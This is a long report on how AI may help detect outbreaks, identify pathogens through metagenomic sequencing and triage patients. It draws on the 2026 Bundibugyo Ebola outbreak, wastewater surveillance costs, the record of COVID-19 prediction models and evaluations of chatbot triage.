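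Even if only one alarm in twelve is a real outbreak, checking every alarm is worthwhile if catching an outbreak early prevents a loss more than twelve times the cost of one check. Two phone calls can settle many rumors, so those are easily worth checking. In a conflict zone, a check may require days of travel and a flight to the capital with the samples, and a ministry can't do that a hundred times to find nine outbreaks.

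Human review helps by acting as a second filter. If editors discard 90 of the 100 false alarms and one of the 9 true ones, 18 alarms remain and 8 of them are real. But a second outbreak is missed. Even with better software, a ministry must therefore decide how many missed outbreaks it will accept to spare its staff false alarms.

Developers can't measure a real system's sensitivity this precisely, because nobody has a full list of the outbreaks that went unnoticed. They can only test the system against outbreaks that were eventually confirmed.

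### Four unexplained clusters in the spring of 2026

Three members of the BEACON team went back through its reports for March and April, before the Ebola epidemic came to light. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, describe four clusters that looked like viral hemorrhagic fever:

| Date | Place | Illness | Test results |
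|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu, DRC | One suspected Ebola case | No public result |
| 10 March | Bulape, Kasaï, DRC | One death; several neighbors reportedly ill | Ebola test negative, by unofficial reports |
| 30 March | Mpanda, Burundi, near the DRC border | 35 people ill, 5 deaths | Negative for Ebola, Marburg and more than 200 pathogens; sequencing pending |
| 22 April | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola, Marburg, yellow fever and Rift Valley fever |

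In each case, investigators went out, the first tests found nothing, and no confirmed cause became public. In Kasaï, the local clinic had to ask for basic protective equipment.

Bhadelia and colleagues want the four clusters investigated both for a possible link to the Bundibugyo outbreak and as risks in their own right. They do not claim that the clusters belonged to the outbreak. Kasaï is far from Ituri, and more common diseases can look like hemorrhagic fever. They also observe that the region often has clusters that are never diagnosed, and that the Ituri outbreak was unusual only because its case count kept growing. A reader of BEACON in April therefore faced the false-alarm problem, with no way to tell which unexplained cluster, if any, was the start of an epidemic.

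Officials did not need BEACON to learn of these events, either. The Congolese health ministry acknowledged the North Kivu case on the evening of BEACON's report, WHO and other agencies supported Burundi's investigation, and WHO's South Sudan office announced the fourth cluster itself. BEACON added a public request for information and, for some clusters, a public follow-up.

### Ten days from alert to confirmation

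The alert that reached WHO on 5 May came from Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in Ituri. Kapila argues that the deaths of four health workers there were the classic sign of a hemorrhagic fever because, unlike Ebola, the other fevers common in Ituri rarely kill the people caring for patients.

The provincial laboratory in Bunia ran the standard Ebola test, which can't detect the Bundibugyo species, on 20 samples, and all 20 were negative. A rapid response team investigated in depth on 13 May. On 15 May, the national laboratory in Kinshasa found an Ebola-family virus in eight samples, and sequencing identified it as Bundibugyo, according to WHO (2026). WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, although its bulletin dates the decision to 16 May. The Director-General kept the declaration in force after WHO's emergency committee met again on 18 August, according to Global.health (2026).

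Laboratories confirmed the cause about three weeks after the first known patient fell ill on 24 April. The alert took eleven days to reach WHO, and confirmation took another ten. (WHO's bulletin gives the gap as four weeks, but its dates do not support that.) *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cases were doubling about every ten days early in the outbreak. At that rate, infections roughly doubled before the alert reached WHO and doubled again before laboratories identified the cause.

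Detection software could have shortened only the first of those two delays. If it had flagged the deaths in late April, the samples would probably have gone to the same laboratory in Bunia, and the same test would have missed the virus. The deaths might then have become a fifth unexplained cluster. Kapila cites an analysis that likewise suggests signals were available from sources including ProMED, HealthMap and EIOS, and that the failure lay elsewhere.

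However, the virus had been spreading for weeks before 24 April, and an alert in March could have mattered a great deal. Software could have raised one only if someone had written about those first patients in a form a program could find, and nobody knows whether anyone did.

Following up clusters that have already tested negative may be a more promising use of AI. Software could keep a list of these clusters, compare their symptoms and locations, and notify officials when a result is overdue or a new cluster resembles an old one. It would raise few new alarms, because investigators have already judged these clusters worth a visit. This is only a proposal, and it would work only if governments shared their test results.

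### Has detection become faster?

WHO's African office believes AI has detected outbreaks sooner. ICT&health's interview with Koua attributes a fall in detection time from seven days to two to epidemic intelligence. This is the most encouraging figure available, and it comes from real use. But epidemic intelligence includes far more than AI. Koua also describes routine weekly disease reports, a mobile-phone system for community alerts, and a shared database of laboratory results, any of which might have shortened detection. To separate their effects, researchers would need a comparison, such as one between countries that adopted EIOS at different times.

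The delay also depends on when the count starts. Two days is plausible if it starts with the first public report and ends when that report reaches an analyst's screen. If it starts when the first patient falls ill, as it does for Ebola under the 7-1-7 target, the DRC took at least 11 days in 2026, while EIOS was in daily use in the region. The claim therefore falls short of the highest evidence grade, measured benefit.

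Published research doesn't settle whether AI can detect an outbreak sooner. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* (Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie, 2025) reviews 67 studies and names earlier detection as one of the main benefits, but the number of papers that expect this benefit doesn't show that anyone has achieved it. Many of the 67 are reviews or proposals, and one predicts strokes and heart failure in people with high blood pressure.

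The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has tested language models on EIOS material. Its technical report, *The Digital Health Perspectives* (2026), describes working prototypes and warns that the models invent facts and are slow to absorb new knowledge. To reduce errors, the researchers combine the answers of several models, since one model's mistake may not recur in the others. Consoli, Markov and colleagues (2025) used this method to turn WHO's outbreak notices into a dataset that updates daily. The dataset should help people study past outbreaks and compare new ones with them, but it can't give an earlier warning, because WHO publishes a notice only after it knows about the event.

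In August, the Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) reported that AI can combine scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. It described the research as exploratory, which places the work among tests on past data, and called for human oversight before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

The time AI saves can also be small. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* describes a small randomized trial in Japan in which five experienced reviewers extracted data from mpox papers with or without an AI summary. They took 27.5 minutes on average with the summary and 34.5 without it. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and papers, the estimated saving was 7.9 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes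 lost. The trial included only 20 tasks, and its results are consistent with the AI making no difference. The reviewers used o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and newer models may do better. Even so, faster data extraction would not have changed much in Bunia, where the wait was for a laboratory result.

A European pilot could soon provide better evidence. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) plans to introduce Epi+, a multilingual event-based surveillance platform, in nine pilot countries in 2027, and it trained 40 national specialists in Rome in November, according to its *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026). If those countries record when Epi+ first flagged each event, when officials learned of it by other routes, and how many alarms were false, they could measure the days of warning gained and the staff time spent.

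WHO has set a far more ambitious target. The five-year strategy that its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence launched in October 2026 aims for every country to be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance by 2030 (WHO, 2026). For Ebola, this can't mean 24 hours from the first infection, because symptoms take 2 to 21 days to appear. The clock could start when a cluster becomes visible, but countries would then need to agree on what counts as visible. Understanding a threat is also harder than detecting it, and software alone won't get countries to do both within a day. Officials in the five countries that Bochner and colleagues studied missed even a seven-day detection target almost half the time, and in the DRC the virus wasn't identified until ten days after the alert.

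### Why governments may prefer not to know

Reporting an outbreak may hurt a country's economy. In 2021, after scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, other countries imposed travel bans on southern Africa that severely damaged the region's tourism. In Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* (2026), Robert Agyarko and nine co-authors conclude that hiding an outbreak's severity can be economically rational.

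They propose a fund or insurance scheme that would pay countries quickly after they report an outbreak. Payment would follow automatically once WHO declared an international emergency or a pandemic emergency, without a lengthy damage assessment. Poorer countries would receive more, and rich countries would receive nothing. They chose this trigger because it already exists and would allow payment within days.

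The trigger comes late. WHO declared the 2026 emergency 12 days after the alert, when officials already knew of hundreds of suspected cases. A country that reported a cluster of five cases and stopped it there would never receive a payment, though the fund should reward that most. Smaller payments for early reports would address this, but the fund would need a way to tell which reports are genuine, and the false-alarm calculation suggests that most early reports would not lead to a confirmed outbreak.

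AI both weakens and strengthens a government's incentive to hide an outbreak. The International Health Regulations let WHO act on unofficial reports, so a government gains less from silence if an AI system is likely to find the news anyway. But the system depends on doctors, journalists and residents who dare to publish, and a government that fears exposure can pressure them, as the police did with Li Wenliang. Automated alerts can also harm a country that has done nothing wrong. If airlines or trading partners react to unconfirmed signals, a hundred false alarms could do more economic damage than the nine true ones.

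WHO can reduce that harm by asking a government privately before telling the public. BEACON publishes its requests for information, which makes them harder for officials to ignore but also exposes a country to the consequences of a false alarm. There is a case for having both, because a private inquiry would have left outsiders unable to notice that four clusters had gone unexplained.

### The cost to privacy

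In a small outbreak, the village, age and date of death in a report may be enough to identify a patient, and Ebola survivors and their families often face stigma. The risk of identification grows when software combines a news story with social media posts and travel records. *Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence for disease-surveillance purposes*, by Tornimbene, Leiva Rioja and colleagues, lists data privacy and prejudice among the main problems with AI surveillance. Prejudice can be unintentional. Communities that post a lot online produce more signals, so a system may direct suspicion at them and overlook places that publish little.

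AI could speed up detection most by using clinic records, which may describe a strange illness days before anyone talks to a reporter. But clinic records also pose the greatest privacy risks, while published news poses the least. They contain HIV results, pregnancies and addresses, and patients may avoid clinics if they think the police or an employer can see their records. In an epidemic like the one in the DRC, where many people already die at home, that would slow detection.

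Some designs reduce the exposure. Paudyal and colleagues ran their language model on their own equipment, so they did not have to send the text to an outside company. A hospital could do the same, send the health ministry only a count of unusual cases, and release names only after an investigator has a reason to ask. Healthbeat describes an even less intrusive use, so far only proposed, in which AI agents would notice when a laboratory's or clinic's reports suddenly drop off and send it a reminder. This would require only the number of reports from each facility, and would help with the broken data links that reviewers found in Uganda and elsewhere.

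## Can AI help identify a pathogen that standard tests miss?

Finding a cluster of illness sooner does little good if the laboratory then tests for the wrong disease. Metagenomic sequencing can reveal a pathogen that nobody suspected, and several programs already use it on sewage. AI's part is still small, because ordinary software does most of the sorting of the sequences and AI takes over much of the final checking. The harder problems are that detecting a rare virus takes a lot of sequencing and that laboratories are scarce where new diseases tend to appear.

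### Why a test returns a false negative

Most laboratory tests for viruses use the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR. The laboratory adds primers, short pieces of synthetic genetic material that stick to one matching stretch of the virus's genome, and an enzyme copies that stretch until there is enough for a machine to detect. If the stretch is missing or has changed too much, the primers don't stick, and the test comes back negative even though the patient has the virus.

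A standard test can miss a relative of its target virus, as in Ituri in May 2026, when the standard Ebola test missed the Bundibugyo species. It can also miss the target virus itself if that virus has mutated. In *Metagenomics*, Alessandro Zulli of the US biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, who has designed dozens of PCR tests for wastewater, gives the example of mpox. A new strain, clade Ib, lacked the entire segment that the existing test detected. Its outbreak began in September 2023, scientists identified the strain in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it came out in August.

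Zulli also reports that in the summer of 2025, wastewater in Palo Alto, California, contained about as much influenza A as at a winter peak, but clinics saw no matching rise in cases. PCR tests for five subtypes detected none of them. Sequencing then identified an unusual subtype that the tests did not cover.

Test makers can guard against small mutations by designing tests that look for several genes at once. In late 2020, a widely used COVID-19 test looked for three, so it still worked when a mutation in the Alpha variant kept it from detecting one of them. Looking for several known genes doesn't help with a virus nobody has seen before.

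Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*, compare three ways to sequence a sample:

| Method | What it can find | Sensitivity | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR-based sequencing | Pathogens for which someone has designed primers | Highest | Fastest and usually cheapest |
| Hybrid capture, which fishes out listed pathogens before sequencing | A long list of known pathogens | Between the other two | Between the other two |
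| Metagenomic sequencing | In theory anything, including unknown pathogens | Depends on how much the laboratory sequences | Usually at least several days; most expensive |

### From a sample to an alert

CASPER, a network of US laboratories that includes SecureBio, applies this process to sewage. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's first 1,206 samples, which came from 27 sites serving 13 million people in nine states.

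A treatment plant typically collects a little sewage at intervals over a day and pools it. A laboratory concentrates the viruses, extracts the genetic material and loads it into a sequencer, which reads about a billion pairs of short fragments per sample.

Software then removes the background sequences. In sewage, these come mostly from bacteria, many of which live in the pipes rather than in people. Only about one in 10,000 CASPER sequences comes from a human virus, according to *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026). In a patient's blood or sputum, the background is mostly the patient's own DNA. Removing human sequences also protects privacy, since untargeted sequencing can pick up sensitive genetic information.

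The software compares what remains with a database of known genomes. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes automated alerts for known pathogens of concern and a separate search for signs of genetic engineering. Matching can also identify the strain. In late 2025, it showed that measles fragments in one wastewater sample came from the circulating virus and not from a recently vaccinated person, which the older PCR tests could not distinguish.

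Some fragments match no known sequence, but that is rarely a sign of danger, because most of the world's viruses are still undescribed, as Cooke points out in *Preparing for the unknown*. Growth is a better clue. If infections double every five days, the virus's share of the sample grows about 2.6-fold each week and almost fiftyfold in four weeks. Few harmless sewer microbes would grow that fast for that long. To see the trend, though, analysts need more than a handful of fragments in the early weeks, when the virus is rarest.

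### What machine learning adds

The usual matching programs, which don't use AI, line up each fragment with reference genomes and look for close matches. According to *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025), such methods can miss variants that differ greatly from the reference and typically take one to two hours per sample.

Machine learning is used in three steps, starting with sequencing. Nanopore sequencers pull a strand of DNA or RNA through a tiny pore, producing an electrical signal that a neural network translates into genetic letters.

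At the matching step, a learned model can replace or supplement the database. METAGENE-1, for example, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.5 trillion genetic letters from wastewater, according to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026). It turns each fragment into a list of numbers that a small classifier can use to estimate what kind of organism the fragment came from. In principle, this could detect a distant relative of a known virus that database matching would miss. But METAGENE-1's developers tested it on benchmarks, which use past data, and a short fragment often holds too little information for any method to identify its source. Analysts may therefore need to rebuild the longer sequence around a suspicious fragment, and SecureBio has conventional software for this.

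AI has so far helped most clearly at the last step, reviewing flagged fragments. The CASPER release contains 1.2 trillion pairs of fragments, so one false flag per 100 million pairs would leave 12,000 to check. SecureBio (2026) reports that rising volumes threatened to overwhelm its expert reviewers. It now gives the flagged fragments to frontier language models, along with background on each sequence, a public tool for searching genetic databases and review criteria. The models handle the clear cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80 percent.

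SecureBio measured the staff time saved in real use, but it gave no figure for dangerous sequences that the models wrongly dismissed. One such error could matter more than all the hours saved. Mixing harmless test sequences into the queue would show how often the models make this error.

So far, SecureBio's models analyze only the small fraction of genetic fragments that conventional software has already flagged. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes using frontier models to analyze billions of fragments a day.

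### How many people catch the virus before sequencing detects it?

*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, gives the best estimates of how much of a virus reaches the sequencer when a given share of the population is infected. Most of the team worked at SecureBio's detection group, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. They combined sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses.

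They treated a virus as detected once 100 of its fragments, or reads, had accumulated. Each week's reads are roughly proportional to that week's new infections, so the running total is proportional to the number of people infected so far. For a fixed amount of weekly sequencing, this gives

C = K / (a × N),

where C is the percentage of the population infected by the time of detection, K is the number of reads required, N is the number of reads sequenced each week, and a is the virus's share of all reads when 1 percent of people catch it in a week.

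In the most favorable study, a was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the COVID-19 virus, or about one read in 4 million. With K at 100 and 420 million reads a week, C is 1 percent. The full model gives almost the same requirement, 430 million. Ten times as many reads lower C to 0.1 percent, and a hundred times as many, about 42 billion a week, lower it to 0.01 percent. In a city of one million, that hundredfold increase means detecting the virus after 100 infections instead of 10,000. If infections double every five days, detection comes 33 days sooner.

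Money stretches further than that suggests, because larger sequencing runs cost less per read. These are the estimated annual costs for one site to detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19:

| Source of the data | Detected at 1% infected | Detected at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| First California study | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Second California study | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
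| Ohio study | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |
| First California study, hybrid capture | $69,100 | $69,100 |
| Second California study, hybrid capture | $101,000 | $287,000 |

Detecting the same virus costs hundreds of times more with one study's methods and sewers than with another's. Grimm and colleagues suspect that differences in laboratory procedure and in the sewers, such as how much stormwater they carry, explain the gap. Better laboratory practice might therefore lower costs more than better software.

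Hybrid capture makes detection far cheaper, but only for the viruses its probes target, and it may make unknown viruses harder to detect. Gut viruses are easier to detect than respiratory ones. Two of the three studies estimated that detecting a virus like norovirus at 0.01 percent would cost less than $150,000 a year without hybrid capture.

Even detection at 0.01 percent may come late for a disease that quickly puts people in hospital, because doctors would probably notice it first. Deep sequencing of sewage would help most against an infection that spreads for weeks with mild symptoms or none.

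The estimates also leave out the delay before officials hear of a detection. In CASPER's fastest result so far, its partners collected a sample on 9 March 2026 and told a health department seven days later that it contained measles. At a five-day doubling time, a virus detected at 0.01 percent would have reached 0.026 percent by the time officials heard. SecureBio sees a way to cut the delay to five days and eventually, with heavy investment, to three. Faster analysis alone can't do that, because the week also includes shipping, laboratory work and the sequencing run.

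By March, CASPER had detected measles 21 times. The first detection corresponded to a single case in an area of more than a million people. SecureBio says it can't judge CASPER's sensitivity without knowing how many measles cases the system missed.

### Sampling travelers

Wastewater from aircraft contains fewer sewer bacteria than city wastewater. At Boston's Logan airport, McLaren and collaborators found that human viruses typically made up about 13 times as large a share of the sequences as in city wastewater. McLaren estimates that if one person in 1,000 is infected, detecting the COVID-19 virus takes about $1,000 of sequencing with city wastewater and $75 with aircraft wastewater. The comparison covers four days at one airport. A pooled aircraft sample also contains waste from far fewer people, so it may miss rare infections.

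Reddy, Tsui and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring*, estimate that in England and Wales, sampling aircraft wastewater would detect a virus like the COVID-19 virus 22 to 26 days earlier than sampling in intensive-care units, when there would be 22 to 43 times fewer cases. The model assumes that airports test a quarter to half of aircraft, chosen at random. The estimate comes from a simulation and compares aircraft sampling with a slow alternative, since patients reach intensive care late in their illness.

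The value of a positive result depends on the virus. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that PCR found the COVID-19 virus in 98.3 percent of airport air samples, but its levels did not track those in wastewater, travelers' nasal swabs or national data, whereas influenza levels did. A test that is nearly always positive is no use for spotting a change, so for common viruses, identifying the variant matters more than detecting the virus.

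Nasal swabs often readily pick up respiratory viruses that are hard to detect in sewage. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* presents pooled nasal swabs as a complement to sewage monitoring, and its Boston program had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March 2026.

### Testing patients

Clinical metagenomics applies the same method to a patient's sample. Doctors can link the result directly to an illness and act on it, which they can't do with sewage. *Threat Net* (Sharma, Pannu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a network that would sequence samples from hospital emergency departments, where patients with a new disease are likely to turn up. So far, hospitals use the method only on a small scale. Cooke mentions that it was recently adopted in the UK for travelers who return with a fever.

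Cost is one reason not to sequence every specimen. *Clinical Metagenomics Is Increasingly Accurate and Affordable to Detect Enteric Bacterial Pathogens* compares sequencing with culture, the standard method of growing bacteria from stool. Detecting 90 percent of the infections that culture caught took 124 to 519 Canadian dollars of sequencing materials per specimen, while a PCR test for four common gut bacteria cost 25 dollars. Prices fell during the project, which ran from 2014 to 2019, but a hospital that expects a common infection still has good reason to start with PCR and sequence only severe cases that remain unexplained.

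AI can also help design the cheaper tests. Software can search thousands of genomes for a stretch that every known strain shares and other microbes lack, and a trained model can predict which primers will work. But design was already quick. In January 2020, a Berlin laboratory published a test for the new coronavirus within days of the release of its genome. For mpox clade Ib, a validated test was published seven months after the strain was identified. Validation needs samples from patients, which AI can't supply.

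Software may help more by monitoring the tests already in use. In late 2024, the tests used by WastewaterSCAN, a monitoring program based at Stanford University, missed one influenza subtype because of a mutation. Its staff now compare their tests every month with the latest influenza sequences. Health agencies could automate the same check for other diseases and warn laboratories before a test starts to fail. Image classifiers can also help people read a faint line on a rapid test, but that doesn't help if the test is for the wrong virus.

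### Why an alert needs a second test

During the 2026 World Cup, the wastewater company Biobot used hybrid capture to look for more than 3,000 viruses at 14 US sites. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that rubella appeared repeatedly at one site. The level stayed flat, whereas an outbreak would have grown or faded, and the sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. The most likely source was a facility in the area that makes rubella products. Biobot could not confirm this because no validated PCR test for rubella in wastewater was available.

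The other common sources of error are laboratory contamination and fragments that join by accident during sequencing. Both can look like a new organism, and a second test on a fresh sample usually exposes them. Reddy and colleagues also found that confirmatory testing substantially improves confidence in aircraft detections.

Once Biobot had worrying results, it told its partners in under 12 hours on average. Health departments then asked how much to trust a result at low concentration and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. Matus and Harrison conclude that the response now needs more investment than sequencing does.

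Sampling is also uneven. Sewage sampling misses towns without sewers, and CASPER's sites are all in the United States. Testing aircraft wastewater extends coverage to other countries, but only to people who can afford to fly. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* models 20 airports around the world and shows that choosing less busy ones generally delays detection.

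### The evidence and the bill

Metagenomic sequencing finds known viruses in real use, but published estimates of how much earlier it would catch a new one come from models and past data. Its evidence grade as an early-warning tool is therefore "test on past data." The AI review of flags has stronger evidence, but only for its effect on staff time.

Most of the investment would go to things other than AI. Adalja and colleagues cite a Houston program that tests wastewater for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, testing twice a week would cost $52,000 a year per site, or $52 million for 1,000 sites. US federal funding for genomic surveillance averaged about $360 million a year from 2020 to 2025 and fell to $155 million in 2026. The president has requested $70 million for 2027. The UK is expanding its own program with £3 million, according to *Sewage detectives* (2026), a post by the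 UK Health Security Agency.

Places like Ituri need sequencers, reagents, reliable power and trained staff before any of this software is useful. Bundibugyo virus was already in the reference databases in May 2026, so staff in Bunia with a working sequencer could have identified it by ordinary matching, without waiting for samples to reach Kinshasa.

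## Can AI sort patients safely when hospitals are overwhelmed?

Hospitals have to sort patients even when no laboratory has identified the disease. Simple point scores that a nurse can add up by hand have the best record for this. Researchers built hundreds of other prediction models during COVID-19, and most were too flawed to trust. Language models now help clinicians avoid some errors, but in a randomized trial in Kenya, patients whose clinicians used one did not clearly recover more often.

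### Three decisions and two kinds of mistake

A person at home who types symptoms into a website or chatbot wants to know whether to seek care. The software has only that person's description, with no pulse or oxygen reading. At the hospital door, a nurse has a few minutes and a set of vital signs to decide who is seen first. On the ward, staff have blood tests and repeated measurements to help predict who will get worse soon, so they can move those patients to intensive care in time.

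Under-triage means treating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means the opposite. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* explains how each can cause harm in an emergency department. Under-triage delays the recognition of life-threatening illness. Over-triage takes staff away from sicker patients and adds to crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes. In a pandemic, over-triage also puts people with minor illnesses in waiting rooms with infectious patients, and under-triage may leave a contagious patient at home with their family.

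### An example with 100 patients and 20 beds

Suppose 100 patients with a new disease come to a hospital that has 20 free beds, and 20 of the patients will become severely ill. A tool with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 18 of the severe patients and wrongly sends 2 home. It also flags 8 of the 80 patients who would have recovered at home, so the hospital has 26 flagged patients for 20 beds.

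If staff fill the beds from the flagged group in no particular order, about 14 beds go to severe patients and 6 to people who did not need them. Without any tool, first come, first served would put only about 4 severe patients in those beds. The results change as severe cases become more common:

| Severe cases among the 100 | Severe and flagged | Severe but sent home | Mild but flagged | Flagged patients without a bed | Severe patients in the 20 beds |
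|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 8 | 6 | about 14 |
| 40 | 36 | 4 | 6 | 22 | about 17 |

Half of the tool's flags are false when severe cases are rare. When severe cases are common, most flags are right, but the tool sends home four times as many severe patients. In the last row, 23 severe patients have no bed, and even a perfect tool would leave 20 without one. A yes-or-no flag is little help then, because staff have to choose among 36 severe patients.

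The hospital could set a stricter threshold. If the tool caught 80 percent of severe cases and cleared 95 percent of the others, it would flag exactly 20 people in the middle row, 16 of them severe. That puts more severe patients in beds, but it sends 4 severe patients home instead of 2. With the looser threshold, staff know which 6 patients are waiting and can watch them or move them to another hospital.

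Software has only a small part in moving patients between hospitals. Italy lacked a central system for transfers in its first COVID-19 wave. Somebody has to know which hospitals have free, staffed beds, and demand forecasts can help show which will still have them next week. A deterioration model could help pick patients who are sick enough to need a bed in a distant hospital but unlikely to collapse on the way. Most COVID-19 models predicted death, severe illness or admission to intensive care, so a hospital would have to test a model separately for choosing transfer patients.

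### The record from COVID-19

The fullest account of the COVID-19 models is *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020), a review in the medical journal *BMJ* that Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues kept updating for two years. They judged each model's risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or analysis that make a model look more accurate than it will be in practice. By April 2020, they had found 66 models, rated every one at high or unclear risk, and recommended none for use.

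Their final update covers research up to February 2021. It includes 606 prognostic models, which predict how an illness will progress, counting tests of existing models as well as new ones. They rated 545 at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk. Of the 381 newly developed models, 7 were at low risk.

The usual measure of accuracy in these studies is the C index, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who gets worse than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. New models at low risk of bias scored between 0.77 and 0.93 when their developers tested them, but scores were between 0.56 and 0.78 in independent tests at low risk of bias. All 22 of those independent results came from one study of 411 patients at a single UK center, so part of the drop may be specific to that hospital.

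Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did no better. A 2021 review by Roberts and colleagues found none robust enough for routine care, according to *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*. The data sets were too small or too mixed, and the developers had not validated the models enough.

Simple scores held up better. *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* describes the 4C Mortality Score, which uses eight facts available at admission: age, sex, number of other illnesses, breathing rate, blood oxygen, level of consciousness and two blood results. Staff add up points to a total between 0 and 21. ISARIC-4C, a British research consortium, derived the score from 35,463 patients in 260 hospitals, 32 percent of whom died, then tested it on 22,361 patients recruited afterwards. An earlier update by Wynants and colleagues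 named it one of two promising models.

The PRIEST score does a similar job for patients arriving at the emergency department. It combines age, sex and how active the patient normally is with NEWS2, an early warning score based on vital signs that British hospitals already used before the pandemic. In the 411-patient test, NEWS2 and a model built on top of it were the best predictors of deterioration. At least on that one small test, the score hospitals already had was still hard to beat a year into the pandemic.

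### Why most of the models failed

Many models were trained on too few patients. The median development study had 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome the model was meant to predict. With so few cases, a model that weighs dozens of variables will fit chance patterns that do not recur in other hospitals.

Developers of other models, which read chest X-rays, often took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their healthy images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such models owed most of their performance to differences between the collections rather than to disease in the lungs. A model could rely on something as simple as a hospital's label in the corner of the film. They warn that testing a model on outside images may not expose the problem, because the same shortcut can exist there too.

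Poorly chosen outcomes caused a different kind of error. Of 13 models that predicted risk in the general population, 8 used a stand-in outcome, such as admission for other kinds of pneumonia. Some studies left out patients who had neither recovered nor died when the study ended. This distorts the estimated risk, because early in an epidemic those patients are numerous and many have the longest illnesses. In a surge, a patient turned away from a full hospital is recorded as not needing intensive care, so models that predict intensive care admission reflect the shortage as well as the disease.

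Developers also seldom checked calibration, which is whether predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10 percent risk of getting worse, about 10 of them should get worse. Only 26 percent of the models in the final review came with a calibration plot. For 69 percent of the new models, the developers did not publish the equation, so other hospitals could not correct the model.

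Even a sound model goes out of date as the patients change. *Six Years of COVID-19* (Siniscalchi, Imbalzano and colleagues, 2026) describes how vaccination, earlier infection and the omicron variant broke the old link between infections and deaths. Hospital admissions are now concentrated among people who are older, have weak immune systems or have several chronic diseases. A model from spring 2020 would overstate the danger to most people infected today.

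Wynants and colleagues expect such changes to upset the size of the predicted risks more than their order, and that is fairly easy to repair. A hospital can keep the model and adjust its output:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

where the log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and a and b come from recent local patients. Suppose the odds of severe illness have doubled for everyone. Then b is 1, a is ln 2, and a patient whose old risk was 20 percent now has a risk of 33 percent. Estimating two numbers takes far fewer patients than building a new model. The QCovid models, which predict the risk of admission and death for the British population, initially underestimated the danger to the people at highest risk, and recalibration fixed this.

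### Chatbots as a first stop

People already ask AI whether they need a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbot triage, cites a poll in which 32 percent of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 percent said a major reason was to get information before deciding whether to see a provider.

The most widely reported test looked at ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how researchers at the New York hospital system wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, access to care and whether someone played down the symptoms. They then compared ChatGPT Health's 960 answers with the judgment of three physicians. It under-triaged 52 percent of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis,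 a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. *CARE-Bench* reports that it also over-triaged 64.8 percent of the cases patients could have managed at home. When someone in the case played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation rose almost twelvefold (Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026)).

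Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, dispute the 52 percent figure, which comes from 33 of 64 answers to variations on just four cases. ChatGPT Health got three of the four right in their basic version. The researchers gave the same cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models under-triaged 17 percent of the emergencies when they had to reply with a single letter, as in the original test, and 50 percent when they could answer in their own words. But every free-text answer scored as under-triage advised seeing a doctor the same day rather than going to the emergency department immediately.

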